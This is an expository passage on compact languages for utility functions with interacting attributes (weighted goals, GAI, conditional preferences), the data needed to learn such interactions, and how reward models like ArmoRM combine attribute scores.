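Two languages can express the same utility function in lists of very different length. Uckelman and colleagues measure the size of a list by how many times attributes appear in it, plus the space needed to store its weights. One language is at least as succinct as another if, for every utility function both can express, its lists need be at most polynomially larger than the other's. It is strictly more succinct if, in addition, the other language's lists grow faster than any polynomial for some family of utility functions.

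Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it contains at least one of ten worked examples, and 0 otherwise. A single disjunction expresses this. To express it in conjunctions, we give a weight of +1 to every conjunction with an odd number of examples and −1 to every nonempty conjunction with an even number. An answer with m examples meets m single goals, m(m − 1)/2 pairs and so on, so its utility is

C(m,1) − C(m,2) + C(m,3) − …,

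where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. By the binomial theorem, (1 − 1)^m equals 1 minus this sum. If m is at least 1, the left side is 0, so the sum is 1, as required. Since every utility function has only one list of conjunctions, no shorter list exists. It contains 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 goals, which mention examples 5,120 times in total.

Suppose instead that an answer is worth 1 if it contains all ten examples and 0 otherwise. A list of conjunctions needs only one entry to express this, but a list of disjunctions needs 1,023, with the same alternating weights. An answer with all ten examples satisfies every disjunction, so it gets the sum of all the weights, which is 1. If some examples are missing, the answer fails exactly those disjunctions that mention only missing examples. Their weights also sum to 1, by the same argument, so the answer gets 1 − 1 = 0. Uckelman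 and colleagues prove that a list of disjunctions is unique as well, so this one can't be shortened either.

So a short list of disjunctions can express strong substitutes, and a short list of conjunctions can express strong complements. With n attributes instead of ten, expressing either one in the other language takes 2ⁿ − 1 goals, so neither language is at least as succinct as the other.

This difference becomes large only when many attributes interact at once. If each goal mentions at most two attributes, there are few possible goals in either language, so translating a list from one language to the other lengthens it at most polynomially. The two worked examples with values 0, 2, 2 and 3 took three goals in either language.

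Leaving out the longer conjunctions shortens the list but makes it inaccurate. If we keep only the single examples and the pairs from the list for "at least one of ten", an answer with all ten examples gets 10 − 45 = −35 instead of 1. Better weights would reduce the error, but no 2-additive utility is exactly right.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure here. For "all ten", a constant reward of 0 is correct for 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, but it is wrong for the best one.

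### Allowing "not", and mixing connectives

If "not" is allowed, conjunctions can express "at least one of ten examples" with only two goals. The first gives every answer 1, and the second, a conjunction of ten denials, gives −1 to an answer that has none of the examples. Chevaleyre and colleagues use nearly the same function to prove that conjunctions with "not" are strictly more succinct than conjunctions without it. When "not" is allowed, conjunctions and disjunctions are equally succinct, because denying a conjunction is the same as asserting a disjunction of denials.

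However, a utility function no longer has a unique list. Uckelman and colleagues give an example in which an outcome is worth 5 if it has attribute p and 3 otherwise. We can write this as a constant of 3 and a weight of 2 on p. We can also list all four combinations of p and an irrelevant attribute q, with a weight of 5 on the two that include p and 3 on the two that don't. In the second list, q appears to matter and to interact with p, although it does neither.

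Some requirements need a very long list of goals unless a goal can mix "and" with "or". Suppose an answer makes ten claims and is worth 1 if it supports each of them with a citation or a derivation, and 0 otherwise. One formula with 20 attributes expresses this: "(citation 1 or derivation 1) and (citation 2 or derivation 2) and ...". Uckelman and colleagues prove that if goals are conjunctions with positive weights, n claims need at least 2ⁿ goals, even if the goals can use "not". Without negative weights to cancel value added by mistake, every goal has to require at least one form of support for each claim. There are 1,024 ways to give each of the ten claims exactly one form of support, and no goal is satisfied by more than one of them, so the list needs at least 1,024 goals. Allowing negative weights doesn't shorten the list if goals can't use "not". Each claim then contributes three terms,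 for the citation, the derivation and both, which multiply out to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions.

Conjunctions are strictly less succinct than general formulas, even when they can use "not" and negative weights. The proof uses a utility that depends on whether the number of attributes present is odd or even. A general formula for this utility grows roughly with the square of the total number of attributes, while the list of conjunctions grows exponentially in the square root of that total. It is hard to imagine a reader with such preferences, so the example with the ten claims seems more relevant to rewards. Uckelman and colleagues left open how formulas that mix "and" and "or" without "not" compare in succinctness with conjunctions that can use "not".

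We could instead list the utility of each outcome in a table, leaving out outcomes worth 0. Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that this table can be longer or shorter than a list of goals. If ten attributes are worth 1 each, ten goals are enough, but the table needs 1,023 entries. If an answer is worth 1 when it has exactly one of the ten attributes and 0 otherwise, the table needs ten entries, but a list of conjunctions without "not" needs all 1,023. The conjunctions have weights of 1 for single attributes, −2 for pairs, 3 for groups of three and so on.

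### Finding the best outcome

A short list isn't much use for choosing an outcome if the best one takes too long to find. We can always calculate the utility of a given outcome easily from a list of goals, because we only have to check each goal once, but finding the outcome with the highest utility can be much harder.

Uckelman and colleagues study the question of whether any outcome reaches a given level of utility. Of the languages they consider, only two, together with their restricted versions, keep it easy:

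- Goals are single attributes or their negations. We can then decide about each attribute separately, and include it if its weight is greater than the weight of its absence.
- Goals use "and" and "or" but not "not", and all weights are positive. An outcome with every attribute meets every goal, so it must be the best.

In all the others, the question is NP-complete, even when no goal mentions more than two attributes. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

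The proof starts from a problem called MAX 2-SAT. We have a list of demands, each of the form "this or that", where either part may contain a "not", and we want to satisfy as many of them as possible. We can translate each demand into conjunctions of at most two attributes:

| Demand | Constant | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p or q | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| p or not q | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| not p or not q | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

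Each row gives 1 when the outcome satisfies the demand and 0 when it doesn't, so the total utility is the number of satisfied demands. A fast method for finding the best outcome under any 2-additive utility would therefore also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly.

Restricting interactions to pairs thus keeps the list short but doesn't make the best outcome easy to find. With ten attributes, a computer can check all 1,024 combinations, but with 50 there are more than 10¹⁵. The difficulty also depends on the signs of the interactions. Polynomial-time methods can maximise any supermodular function, so the hard cases must include some substitutes.

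The easy case with positive weights is of limited use because it assumes that an answer can have every attribute at once. An answer can't be both brief and detailed, for example. We can treat brevity as the absence of detail, which requires "not" in the goals, or penalise the combination, which requires a negative weight, but the easy case allows neither.

### Counting only the best goal

In *Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation*, Uckelman and Endriss (2008) replace the sum with a maximum, so that an outcome is worth the highest weight among the goals it meets. If the goals are single attributes, an outcome is worth as much as its most valuable attribute, and the others add nothing. "At least one of ten attributes" can therefore be expressed with ten goals, and "all ten" with a single goal that is their conjunction.

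Adding "or" no longer lets the language express more utilities. The goal "a or b" with weight 3 has the same effect as separate goals for a and b, each with weight 3. Conjunctions without "not" can express every utility that never falls when an attribute is added.

A list that uses the maximum needs many goals to express plain addition. Every possible utility must appear as the weight of some goal, so the list needs at least as many goals as there are different utilities. If ten attributes are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and their values simply add, every combination has a different utility.

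| Utility | Conjunctions, summed | Disjunctions, summed | Conjunctions, highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten | 1,023 | 1 | 10 |
| All ten | 1 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Ten attributes worth 1, 2, 4, …, 512, added | 10 | 10 | 1,023 |

(The last column leaves out a goal with a weight of 0 that every outcome meets, which gives a utility to outcomes that meet no other goal.)

In return, the best outcome is easy to find. We look for the goal with the highest weight and choose an outcome that meets it. If the goal is a conjunction, we include the attributes it requires and leave out the ones it negates. If the goal is a complicated formula, finding an outcome that meets it may be hard, even if we know one exists.

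Auctions use closely related languages. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods because one good may be worth more or less to them when they also get another. Under the XOR bidding language, the auctioneer may accept at most one of each bidder's bids. The value of a set of goods to a bidder is then their highest bid on any bundle it contains, which is exactly the maximum over conjunctions with positive weights. A bidder can express substitutes by bidding 2 on each of two items and 3 on the pair.

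The OR bidding language lets the auctioneer accept any number of a bidder's bids, provided no two overlap by including the same item. If a bidder offers 2 for each of two items, the pair is worth at least 4, because the auctioneer can accept both bids. The bidder therefore can't express that the second item would be worth only 1. Calculating the value of a given set of items is NP-hard in this language, since it may require choosing among many overlapping bids. Uckelman and Endriss show how to translate OR bids into a sum of weighted goals by adding a very large penalty for accepting two overlapping bids. Calculating the utility of a given choice of bids is then easy, but finding the best choice is still hard.

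In an earlier paper, *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals*, Uckelman and Endriss write that demonstrably no language can express everything, do so as briefly as possible, and also make the best outcome trivial to find. They recommend choosing a language to suit the preferences that people are likely to have. If we expect diminishing returns, for example, we may not need a language that can express every utility.

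### Groups that overlap

Weighted goals need yes-or-no attributes. Generalised additive independence (GAI) also allows attributes with several levels. A utility has this property if it is a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, and an attribute can belong to several groups. For instance,

u = f(correctness, clarity) + g(clarity, length) + h(length, number of examples).

Each term is a table with a value for every combination of levels in its group, so it can represent any interaction within the group. If correctness and clarity each have 11 levels, their table has 121 entries. Correctness and length never appear in the same term here, so they don't interact. The utility is additive if every group contains just one attribute, and unrestricted if one group contains all the attributes.

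For yes-or-no attributes, GAI is another way of organising weighted conjunctions. We can use Möbius inversion to rewrite each table as a weighted sum of conjunctions of the attributes in its group. If no group has more than k attributes, the utility is k-additive. GAI also has the main limitation of short conjunctions. "At least one of ten" has a nonzero weight on the conjunction of all ten attributes, so one group has to contain them all, and its table has 1,024 entries.

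GAI's advantage is that it shows which attributes we need to consider together. We can draw a utility graph with a point for each attribute and a line between any two that share a term. If ten yes-or-no attributes form a chain, in which each one shares a term only with its neighbours, the utility has nine terms with four entries each, or 36 numbers in total.

We can find the best outcome by working back from the end of the chain. For each value of attribute 9, we record the better value of attribute 10 and the utility it adds. Then, for each value of attribute 8, we choose the better value of attribute 9, counting the utility already recorded, and we continue this way down the chain. At attribute 1, we pick the better value and read off the other choices. The work grows in proportion to the length of the chain, even though the number of outcomes doubles with each added attribute.

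The NP-hardness result for pairs still applies when the utility graph is dense. Removing an attribute then means recording the best choice for every combination of its neighbours' values, and there may be too many combinations. A utility with many substitutes can therefore be easy to optimise if its interactions have a simple enough pattern. Gonzales and Perny introduced GAI networks in 2004 for finding out people's utilities, where it also helps to be able to ask about a few attributes at a time.

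### Languages that only rank

Some compact languages describe a ranking without giving any utilities. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) compares languages built from statements that one combination of attribute values is better than another under some condition. A statement may also include "free" attributes, which can take any values without affecting the preference. In the paper's example, a traveller would rather leave now than next month, whatever the destination and means of transport. She prefers to fly if she leaves now and to drive if she leaves later.

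Conditional statements can express preferences that reverse, such as preferring detailed working in correct answers and brevity in incorrect ones, which an additive model can't represent. But if more of each value is always better, conditional statements, like any ranking, can't show whether the values are complements or substitutes.

Restrictions on these languages also make the number of statements grow exponentially. One of Fargier and Mengin's examples has a condition of the same form as "each claim has a citation or a derivation". If conditions can use only "and", replacing that condition takes 2ⁿ statements for n claims. Free attributes can save even more statements. Saying that correctness matters more than any combination of ten other attributes takes one statement with free attributes and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 without them.

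Comparing two outcomes can also be hard, which is never a problem with weighted goals. A set of conditional statements may imply that one outcome is better than another only through a long chain of intermediate steps. Fargier and Mengin cite proofs that the comparison is PSPACE-complete for some of these languages, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. It is easy for lexicographic preference trees, where we start with the most important attribute and work down until the outcomes differ. But a tree that considers one attribute at a time can't represent every ranking. *An extended knowledge compilation map* (Fargier, Mengel and Mengin, 2024), a longer version of the paper, adds GAI utilities to the languages compared.

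### What a neural reward model gains and gives up

A neural network can express both complements and substitutes briefly. Suppose it has already computed which of ten attributes an answer has, and let m be the number the answer has. A common type of unit adds up its inputs, subtracts a threshold and replaces any negative result with 0. The output max(0, m − 9) is 1 if the answer has all ten attributes and 0 otherwise. Similarly, 1 − max(0, 1 − m) is 1 if the answer has at least one. Each takes a single unit with ten inputs. Even the utility that depends on whether m is odd or even, which conjunctions can't express briefly, takes only about ten units.

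A reward model also computes a reward directly from the text, so nobody has to list the attributes in advance or decide whether each answer has them. This is a large practical advantage, since the results about weighted goals all assume that we already know which attributes matter and can recognise them.

If we use a network instead of a list, we lose a statement of the interactions that we can inspect. In a list of conjunctions without "not", the weight of a pair is its interaction when no other attributes are present. The weights inside a network have no such meaning, and different sets of weights can produce the same rewards. We could still recover the interactions from the network's outputs. With ten attributes, we would need an answer for each of the 1,024 combinations, and we could then convert their rewards into conjunction weights by Möbius inversion. But two answers with the same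 attributes may get different rewards because of their wording, so another set of answers could lead to different weights.

We also lose a guarantee when we use an ordinary network. If goals use only "and" and "or" and have positive weights, adding an attribute can never lower the reward. With a network, an improvement may lower the reward for some combinations of attributes, and we might not notice unless we tested those combinations. A network also doesn't make the best outcome easier to find. A small one can count the satisfied demands in MAX 2-SAT, so finding the combination of attributes with the highest reward is NP-hard in general. Developers train a policy to find answers with high rewards instead of trying to solve this problem exactly, and the policy may miss the best answers.

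A network that can express an interaction won't necessarily learn it. If every answer in the training data contains either one worked example or none, "at least one of ten" and a plain count of the examples fit the data equally well. They differ only on answers with two or more examples, where the count raises the reward for each additional one.

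## How much data does it take to learn an interaction?

A couple of hundred comparisons can reveal a large interaction between two attributes, but a small one may take thousands. Even thousands won't help if the data lack certain combinations of the attributes. With many attributes, there are also many possible interactions to look for, so some will seem real by chance.

### A difference of differences

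Earlier, we calculated an interaction of 1.35 as if we knew the exact win rates for clarity, 90% in correct answers and 70% in incorrect ones. In practice, we estimate both rates from a limited number of comparisons, and the errors in both estimates affect the interaction.

If people make the same kind of comparison n times and choose the first answer with probability p, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about

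1/(np(1 − p)).

The square root of the variance is the standard error, which is the typical size of the error. With 100 comparisons of each kind:

- clarity in a correct answer: variance 0.111, standard error 0.33
- clarity in an incorrect answer: variance 0.048, standard error 0.22
- interaction: variance 0.111 + 0.048 = 0.159, standard error 0.40

We estimate the interaction by subtracting one log-odds from the other. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 0.57 to 2.13. So 200 comparisons would probably show that correctness and clarity are complements, but not how strongly they interact.

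A weight is easier to estimate than an interaction. If clarity were worth the same in every answer, all 200 comparisons would measure its weight, and the standard error would be 0.18. When two measurements are equally precise, their difference has twice the standard error of their average, so estimating the difference equally well takes four times as much data. If the interaction is also half as large as the weight, detecting it with the same confidence takes 16 times as much data as detecting the weight.

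The table shows how the number of comparisons needed grows as the interaction shrinks. In every row, we assume that the clearer of two incorrect answers wins 70% of the time, and that we want an 80% chance of detecting the interaction using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The number of comparisons needed of each kind is then 7.85 times the sum of the two values of 1/(p(1 − p)), divided by the square of the interaction.

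| Interaction | Clarity's win rate in correct answers | Comparisons of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 90% | 70 |
| 0.50 | 79% | 340 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1,300 |
| 0.10 | 72% | 7,600 |

These figures assume independent comparisons of many different answers. If 100 people judge the same two answers, we learn a lot about those answers but little about clarity in general.

Comparisons are also less informative when people nearly always agree. With choice rates of 99.9% and 99%, we would need about 6,900 comparisons of each kind to reduce the standard error to 0.40. We can make the choice closer by giving the less clear answer some other advantage, such as an extra example. However, this advantage must be worth the same in correct and incorrect answers, or our estimate will also include the advantage's own interaction with correctness.

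### Which answers the comparisons must include

Suppose every correct answer in the data is also clear. The data then contain answers with neither attribute, answers that are only clear, and answers with both. If these are worth 0, 1 and 6, correctness adds 5 to a clear answer, but we can't tell how much of this is due to the interaction:

| Weight of correctness | Interaction | Value of a correct but unclear answer |
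|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | −2 | 7 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly. They differ only on answers that are correct but unclear, and the data include no comparisons with such answers, so no sample size can separate the interaction from the weight on correctness.

If correct answers are almost always clear, we can separate them in principle, but it takes a lot of data. Say that half of a model's answers are correct, that 98% of the correct ones are clear, and that half of the incorrect ones are clear. Only 1% of all answers are then correct but unclear. Out of 10,000 random pairs, about 1,250 compare a clear incorrect answer with an unclear incorrect one, but only about 98 make the same comparison between correct answers. With the earlier choice rates, the standard error from these comparisons is 0.34, hardly better than the 0.40 we got from 200 well-chosen ones.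 (Comparisons between correct and incorrect answers would improve it somewhat.)

The following comparisons do separate the interaction from the weights:

| Comparison | What its log-odds measure |
|---|---|
| Only clear against neither | weight of clarity |
| Both against only correct | weight of clarity + interaction |
| Only correct against neither | weight of correctness |
| Both against only clear | weight of correctness + interaction |

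The first two rows are enough to estimate the interaction, and adding the third also gives the weight of correctness. The fourth gives a second estimate of the interaction, which helps check the Bradley-Terry model. With 100 comparisons in each row and the choice rates used earlier, the combined standard error is 0.31.

A developer might compare only answers that are both correct and clear against answers that are neither, and correct but unclear answers against clear but incorrect ones. These comparisons include all four kinds of answer. But the first gives only the two weights and the interaction added together, and the second gives only the difference between the two weights, so many values of the interaction would fit both results.

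With more attributes, the same answers can provide evidence about many interactions. If each of ten attributes is present in half of the answers, independently of the others, each pair appears together in a quarter of them. But interactions among larger groups are harder to learn. Only one answer in 1,024 has all ten attributes, and one in 1,024 has none, so random answers contain little evidence about readers who want all ten attributes or readers who want at least one.

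Graded scores introduce another problem, because diminishing returns can look like an interaction. If clarity and correctness have the same score in every answer, their product cl equals c². We then can't tell whether a negative coefficient on cl means the attributes are substitutes or extra correctness matters less and less. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*, a 2019 paper on sorting options into categories, first gives each attribute its own flexible curve and then adds terms for pairs. The curves can account for diminishing returns, but only if the scores vary separately enough to tell the two explanations apart.

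### What learning theory guarantees

Theorists have studied how well an algorithm can learn a person's values for bundles of goods. We can apply their results by treating each attribute of an answer as an item in a bundle.

In *Learning Valuation Functions* (2011), Balcan and colleagues study an algorithm that receives random bundles with their exact values and must estimate the values of most new bundles from the same source to within some factor. For n items and submodular valuations, which have no positive interactions, an efficient algorithm can achieve a factor of about √n, and none can guarantee much better than the cube root of n. With 100 items, these factors are 10 and 4.6, ignoring constants and logarithms. The cube-root limit also applies to gross substitutes, a narrower class. If the algorithm can choose which bundles to ask about, the best factor for submodular valuations is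 still about √n.

Estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 are far too imprecise to reveal an interaction, and even accuracy to within a factor of 1.5 may not be enough to determine its sign. The two worked examples had values of 0, 2, 2 and 3, and an interaction of −1. Estimates of 0, 1.4, 1.4 and 3 are all within a factor of 1.5 of those values, but they give an interaction of +0.2.

However, these limits describe the hardest functions in each class. A utility with interactions only between pairs of attributes is much easier to learn because it has few coefficients. With ten attributes, it has 55 coefficients, so the exact values of 55 suitably chosen answers would determine them all.

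People more often provide comparisons than exact values. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) presents an algorithm that samples about n/ε³ sets, where ε is the error rate it aims for. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set aside some of the sets as landmarks and sort them from worst to best.
2. Use comparisons to place every other set among the landmarks.
3. For each two landmarks, look for a weighted sum that separates the sets below the lower one from the sets above the higher one.
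4. Keep the closest landmarks for which this works, and use their weighted sums to predict new comparisons.

For 50 attributes and an error rate of 10%, this means about 50,000 sets, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If we accept a 5% chance of failure, there are about 106 landmarks. Placing a set among them takes about seven comparisons, so the total is around 350,000 comparisons. The algorithm also assumes that every comparison is correct. Its output only predicts which set is better, so it can't in general tell complements from substitutes, for the reasons given earlier about rankings.

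Guarantees for CES utilities require much less data, but they assume that we already know the interaction parameter. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), also by Balcan and colleagues, considers a consumer who always buys the best bundle she can afford. If we know ρ, we can raise each quantity to the power ρ and treat the utility as a weighted sum. The number of purchases we need to observe is then proportional to

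(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where d is the number of goods, ε is the error rate, and δ is the chance of failure. With ten goods and 5% for both ε and δ, this comes to about 660, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* uses bounds of this kind to show how much data we can save by assuming a particular class of preferences. But here the saving comes partly from assuming ρ, which determines how easily one good can compensate for another.

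*Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2021) studies a learner that sees choices one at a time and can't select them. Its method requires the unknown parameters to multiply known functions of the outcome. Cobb-Douglas utilities fit this form, as do CES utilities if ρ is known, but Leontief utilities don't. Without noise, the method's total excess loss after T choices grows no faster than √T, so the upper bound on the average excess loss is ten times smaller after 10,000 choices than after 100. However, a model can predict these choices well and still have the wrong interaction if the choices never include the combinations that would reveal it.

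### Searching among many possible interactions

A 2-additive Choquet integral also multiplies each score, and the lower score in each pair, by an unknown coefficient and adds the results. Because the scores are known, we can estimate the coefficients by regression. Tehrani and colleagues did this in 2012 by building the Choquet integral into an extension of logistic regression.

For comparisons, we could use the difference in each quantity between the two answers. If one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for clarity, and the other scores 0.4 for both, the differences are 0.5 for correctness, −0.3 for clarity and −0.3 for the lower score. The coefficient on the lower-score difference is the interaction. But if clarity is the lower score in every answer, the clarity and lower-score differences are always equal, and we can't estimate their coefficients separately.

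The number of pairs creates a further difficulty. Ten attributes have 45 possible pairwise interactions, so if none of them is real, tests with a 5% false alarm rate will still find 2.25 on average. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more real interactions. The table assumes 100 comparisons of each kind for every pair.

| Size needed to count as real | Average number of false interactions | Chance of missing a real interaction of 1.35 |
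|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 2.25 | 8% |
| 3.26 standard errors | 0.05 | 45% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting this interaction at the stricter threshold, we would need about 150 comparisons of each kind, instead of 70. More data can reduce both kinds of error, but with a fixed amount of data, reducing one increases the other.

Another approach is to assume that most interactions are zero without deciding in advance which ones. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Herin et al., 2023) presents an algorithm that learns sparse Möbius representations from preference examples, with no prior limit on how many attributes can interact. (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska published a fuller account of learning Choquet integrals in 2024.) It could represent "all ten attributes" with one weight, which a 2-additive model can't do. But "at least one of ten" has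 1,023 nonzero Möbius weights, so assuming that most weights are zero would make this simple preference harder to learn.

We could also look for the fewest interactions that explain a person's preferences. *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020) does this for pairs by solving an optimisation problem, and points out that several sets of pairs may explain the preferences equally well. For example, the reader described earlier prefers detailed working in correct answers and brevity in incorrect ones. One interaction can explain this, either a positive one between correctness and detailed working or a negative one between correctness and brevity. If we choose the wrong one, we miss a real interaction and add a false one.

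Asking people directly could help settle such cases. In the method of *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013), a person can state how criteria interact, as well as compare options. Each statement becomes a constraint on the coefficients. According to the paper, both kinds of information are usually easier to give than the Choquet integral's weights. However, people may not know how their own values interact.

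CHOQOLATE, the image classifier by Kazmierczak and colleagues, limits interactions with a training penalty proportional to the total weight on interaction terms. Each unit in its first layer has p² weights for p inputs, so 226 inputs require 51,076 weights per unit. Without the penalty, a unit could put weight on interaction terms even when its inputs don't interact, because half the minimum of two scores plus half the maximum equals their average. The penalty favours the plain average, which has no interaction terms.

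This training method can also miss real interactions. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight, so a weight that falls close to zero early in training hardly changes afterwards. Kazmierczak and colleagues consider this useful because it leaves each unit with only a few important inputs. CHOQOLATE's accuracy ranked first or second on all four of their main datasets, so its restrictions did little harm to accuracy on those datasets. But it learned from labelled images rather than comparisons, and its inputs were often closely correlated. Its interaction weights may therefore reflect which features occur together, and they are weak evidence of how well the method would recover a person's values.

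Accuracy on new comparisons is a poor guide for setting the threshold or penalty, because models with and without the interaction can be equally accurate. Suppose people choose the clearer answer 90% of the time in one kind of comparison and 70% in the other, with equal numbers of each. A model without the interaction would predict 80% for both. Either model would then pick the clearer answer every time and be right 80% of the time. To tell them apart, we have to check the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted winners.

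### Choosing the next comparison

We can choose each comparison based on the previous answers instead of collecting comparisons at random. Benabbou and colleagues do this to find a good option quickly. Their method, RIGA, keeps track of every set of parameters consistent with the answers so far. It then calculates the most utility the person could lose, under any of these parameters, by accepting a given option instead of the best alternative. RIGA collects more comparisons until this maximum loss is small enough for some option.

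On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, RIGA needed at most 25 comparisons. An earlier method needed between 30 and 60 on smaller problems. A full Choquet integral on seven objectives has 127 weights, and 25 comparisons can't determine them all, but they can narrow the weights enough to recommend a route. An interaction that doesn't affect the recommendation may remain unknown. This is sensible for a single decision but risky for a reward model, which has to score many kinds of answer.

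Benabbou and colleagues also describe NEMO-II, which can start with a weighted sum and switch to a 2-additive Choquet integral to capture more complex preferences. If no utility fits all of a person's answers, NEMO-II discards the oldest answers until a utility fits the rest. But a careless answer could make the switch to a Choquet integral seem necessary even when the person's values are additive, and discarding answers could remove the evidence of a real interaction.

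Bayesian experimental design aims to learn the parameters themselves. It starts with a probability distribution over their possible values (the prior) and chooses the questions expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025) applies this to CES utilities. A simulated participant compares two baskets of three goods and reports the strength of her preference on a sliding scale. The aim is to infer ρ, along with the weights of the goods and the sensitivity of her responses, from ten such questions.

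Barlas and Salako trained several agents to choose the baskets and tested each algorithm on 20,000 simulated participants. The best agents' baskets yielded at least 14.09 nats of information (a unit based on natural logarithms), while random baskets yielded between 11.15 and 12.05. This advantage of at least 2 nats means the agents' baskets narrowed down the parameters roughly eight times further. The agents kept a large advantage when responses were twice as noisy as in training.

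One likely reason is that random baskets are often too easy to compare. Each basket can contain up to 100 units of each good, but at the median sensitivity, a response reaches the end of the scale once one basket is worth about 5.6 units more than the other. Beyond that point, the response doesn't show how much better the basket is, which is also the problem with choice rates near 100%.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, limit how much the baskets can change between questions, since large changes might confuse participants. With a total allowance of 100 units of change, their method gained 5.26 nats of information without planning ahead, 7.03 when it planned one question ahead, and 6.36 when it planned three ahead. They suggest that errors in the method's approximate predictions build up as it looks further ahead.

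These results probably overstate what we could learn from real people. If two baskets are 10 units apart, the noise in a simulated participant's response is equivalent to misjudging the difference between the baskets' values by only 0.055 units. Real people are unlikely to be that precise. The reported information also covers all the parameters together, so we can't tell how much the questions revealed about ρ.

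Both studies also assume that ρ is between 0 and 1, which makes the goods complements in the strict sense. The prior therefore fixes the sign of the interaction before the first question. To learn whether two goods are complements or substitutes, a study would need a prior that allows both, for example one that includes values of ρ above 1.

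## How do reward models combine several attributes?

Most reward models either compute a single score directly from the text, which can reflect any interaction between attributes, or score several attributes separately and add the results, which rules out interactions. Some newer rules transform each score before adding it, which makes it harder for a strength to make up for a weakness but still creates no interactions. Multiplying the scores does create interactions, although not always the ones a developer would want.

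### A single score

A standard reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final hidden state. The reward can still include any interaction between attributes, because those numbers can represent combinations of attributes. Accuracy alone doesn't show which interactions the model has learned, so we would have to compare its rewards for answers with different combinations of attributes.

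Some models output attribute scores but don't use them to calculate the reward. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* describes a network with one output for overall preference and others for separate attributes, each a weighted sum of the same hidden state. Two answers with identical attribute scores can still get different overall scores, so the overall score may include an interaction that the attribute scores don't show.

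### Weights that depend on the prompt

If a developer does calculate the reward from attribute scores, using fixed weights, every interaction between the scores is zero. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered fixed weights too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, they argued, but for little when it asks for help with a maths problem. Their model, ArmoRM, works as follows:

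1. A language model with 8 billion parameters processes the prompt and the answer, and an added layer predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. To counter a bias towards long answers, the model subtracts a fixed multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others.
3. A small network called a gate, which sees only the prompt, produces 19 weights that are never negative and sum to 1.
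4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

Suppose ArmoRM's gate gives clarity a weight of 0.3 for a maths problem and 0.6 for a request to explain something to a child. An extra point of clarity then adds twice as much to the reward for the second prompt. But for either prompt, it adds the same amount to a correct answer as to an incorrect one, because answers to the same prompt get the same weights. ArmoRM can therefore represent interactions between an answer's attributes and the prompt, but not between two attributes of the answer.

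However, the reward is additive only in the 19 scores. If raters give high marks for helpfulness only to answers that are both correct and clear, the helpfulness score contains that interaction, and so does the weighted sum.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. The Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), while ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat. Both models use the same underlying network, so the improvement must come from the new layers and the data used to train them. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't report results for a version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights, so we can't tell how much the gate contributed.

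The gate also makes the reward harder to summarise, because the weights change from prompt to prompt and no single direction describes the reward accurately. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, can therefore use the average of ArmoRM's 19 scoring directions only as an approximation, and it also keeps the directions separate for finer analysis.

### Why rescaling a reward changes the policy

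The next two designs transform rewards before adding them. To see what this does, we need to know how training uses a reward. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant γ times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and u(y) is the reward, the ideal policy under this objective is

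π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/γ).

If one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(d/γ). Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore has no effect. But a transformation that changes the gaps between rewards changes the policy, even if it keeps the answers in the same order.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two answers that people prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 2.3, so when γ is 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 10. If we use the logarithm of each percentage as the reward instead, training multiplies the odds by only 1.01. The smaller shift seems more sensible when the reference answer is already good, because people would hardly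 notice the difference between the two answers and the reward model may not measure it reliably.

Rescaling matters less in best-of-k sampling, where a developer draws k answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking matters, so an increasing transformation of the total reward doesn't change which answer is kept. But transforming each attribute's reward before adding the rewards together can change the ranking.

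### Deriving the log-sigmoid rule

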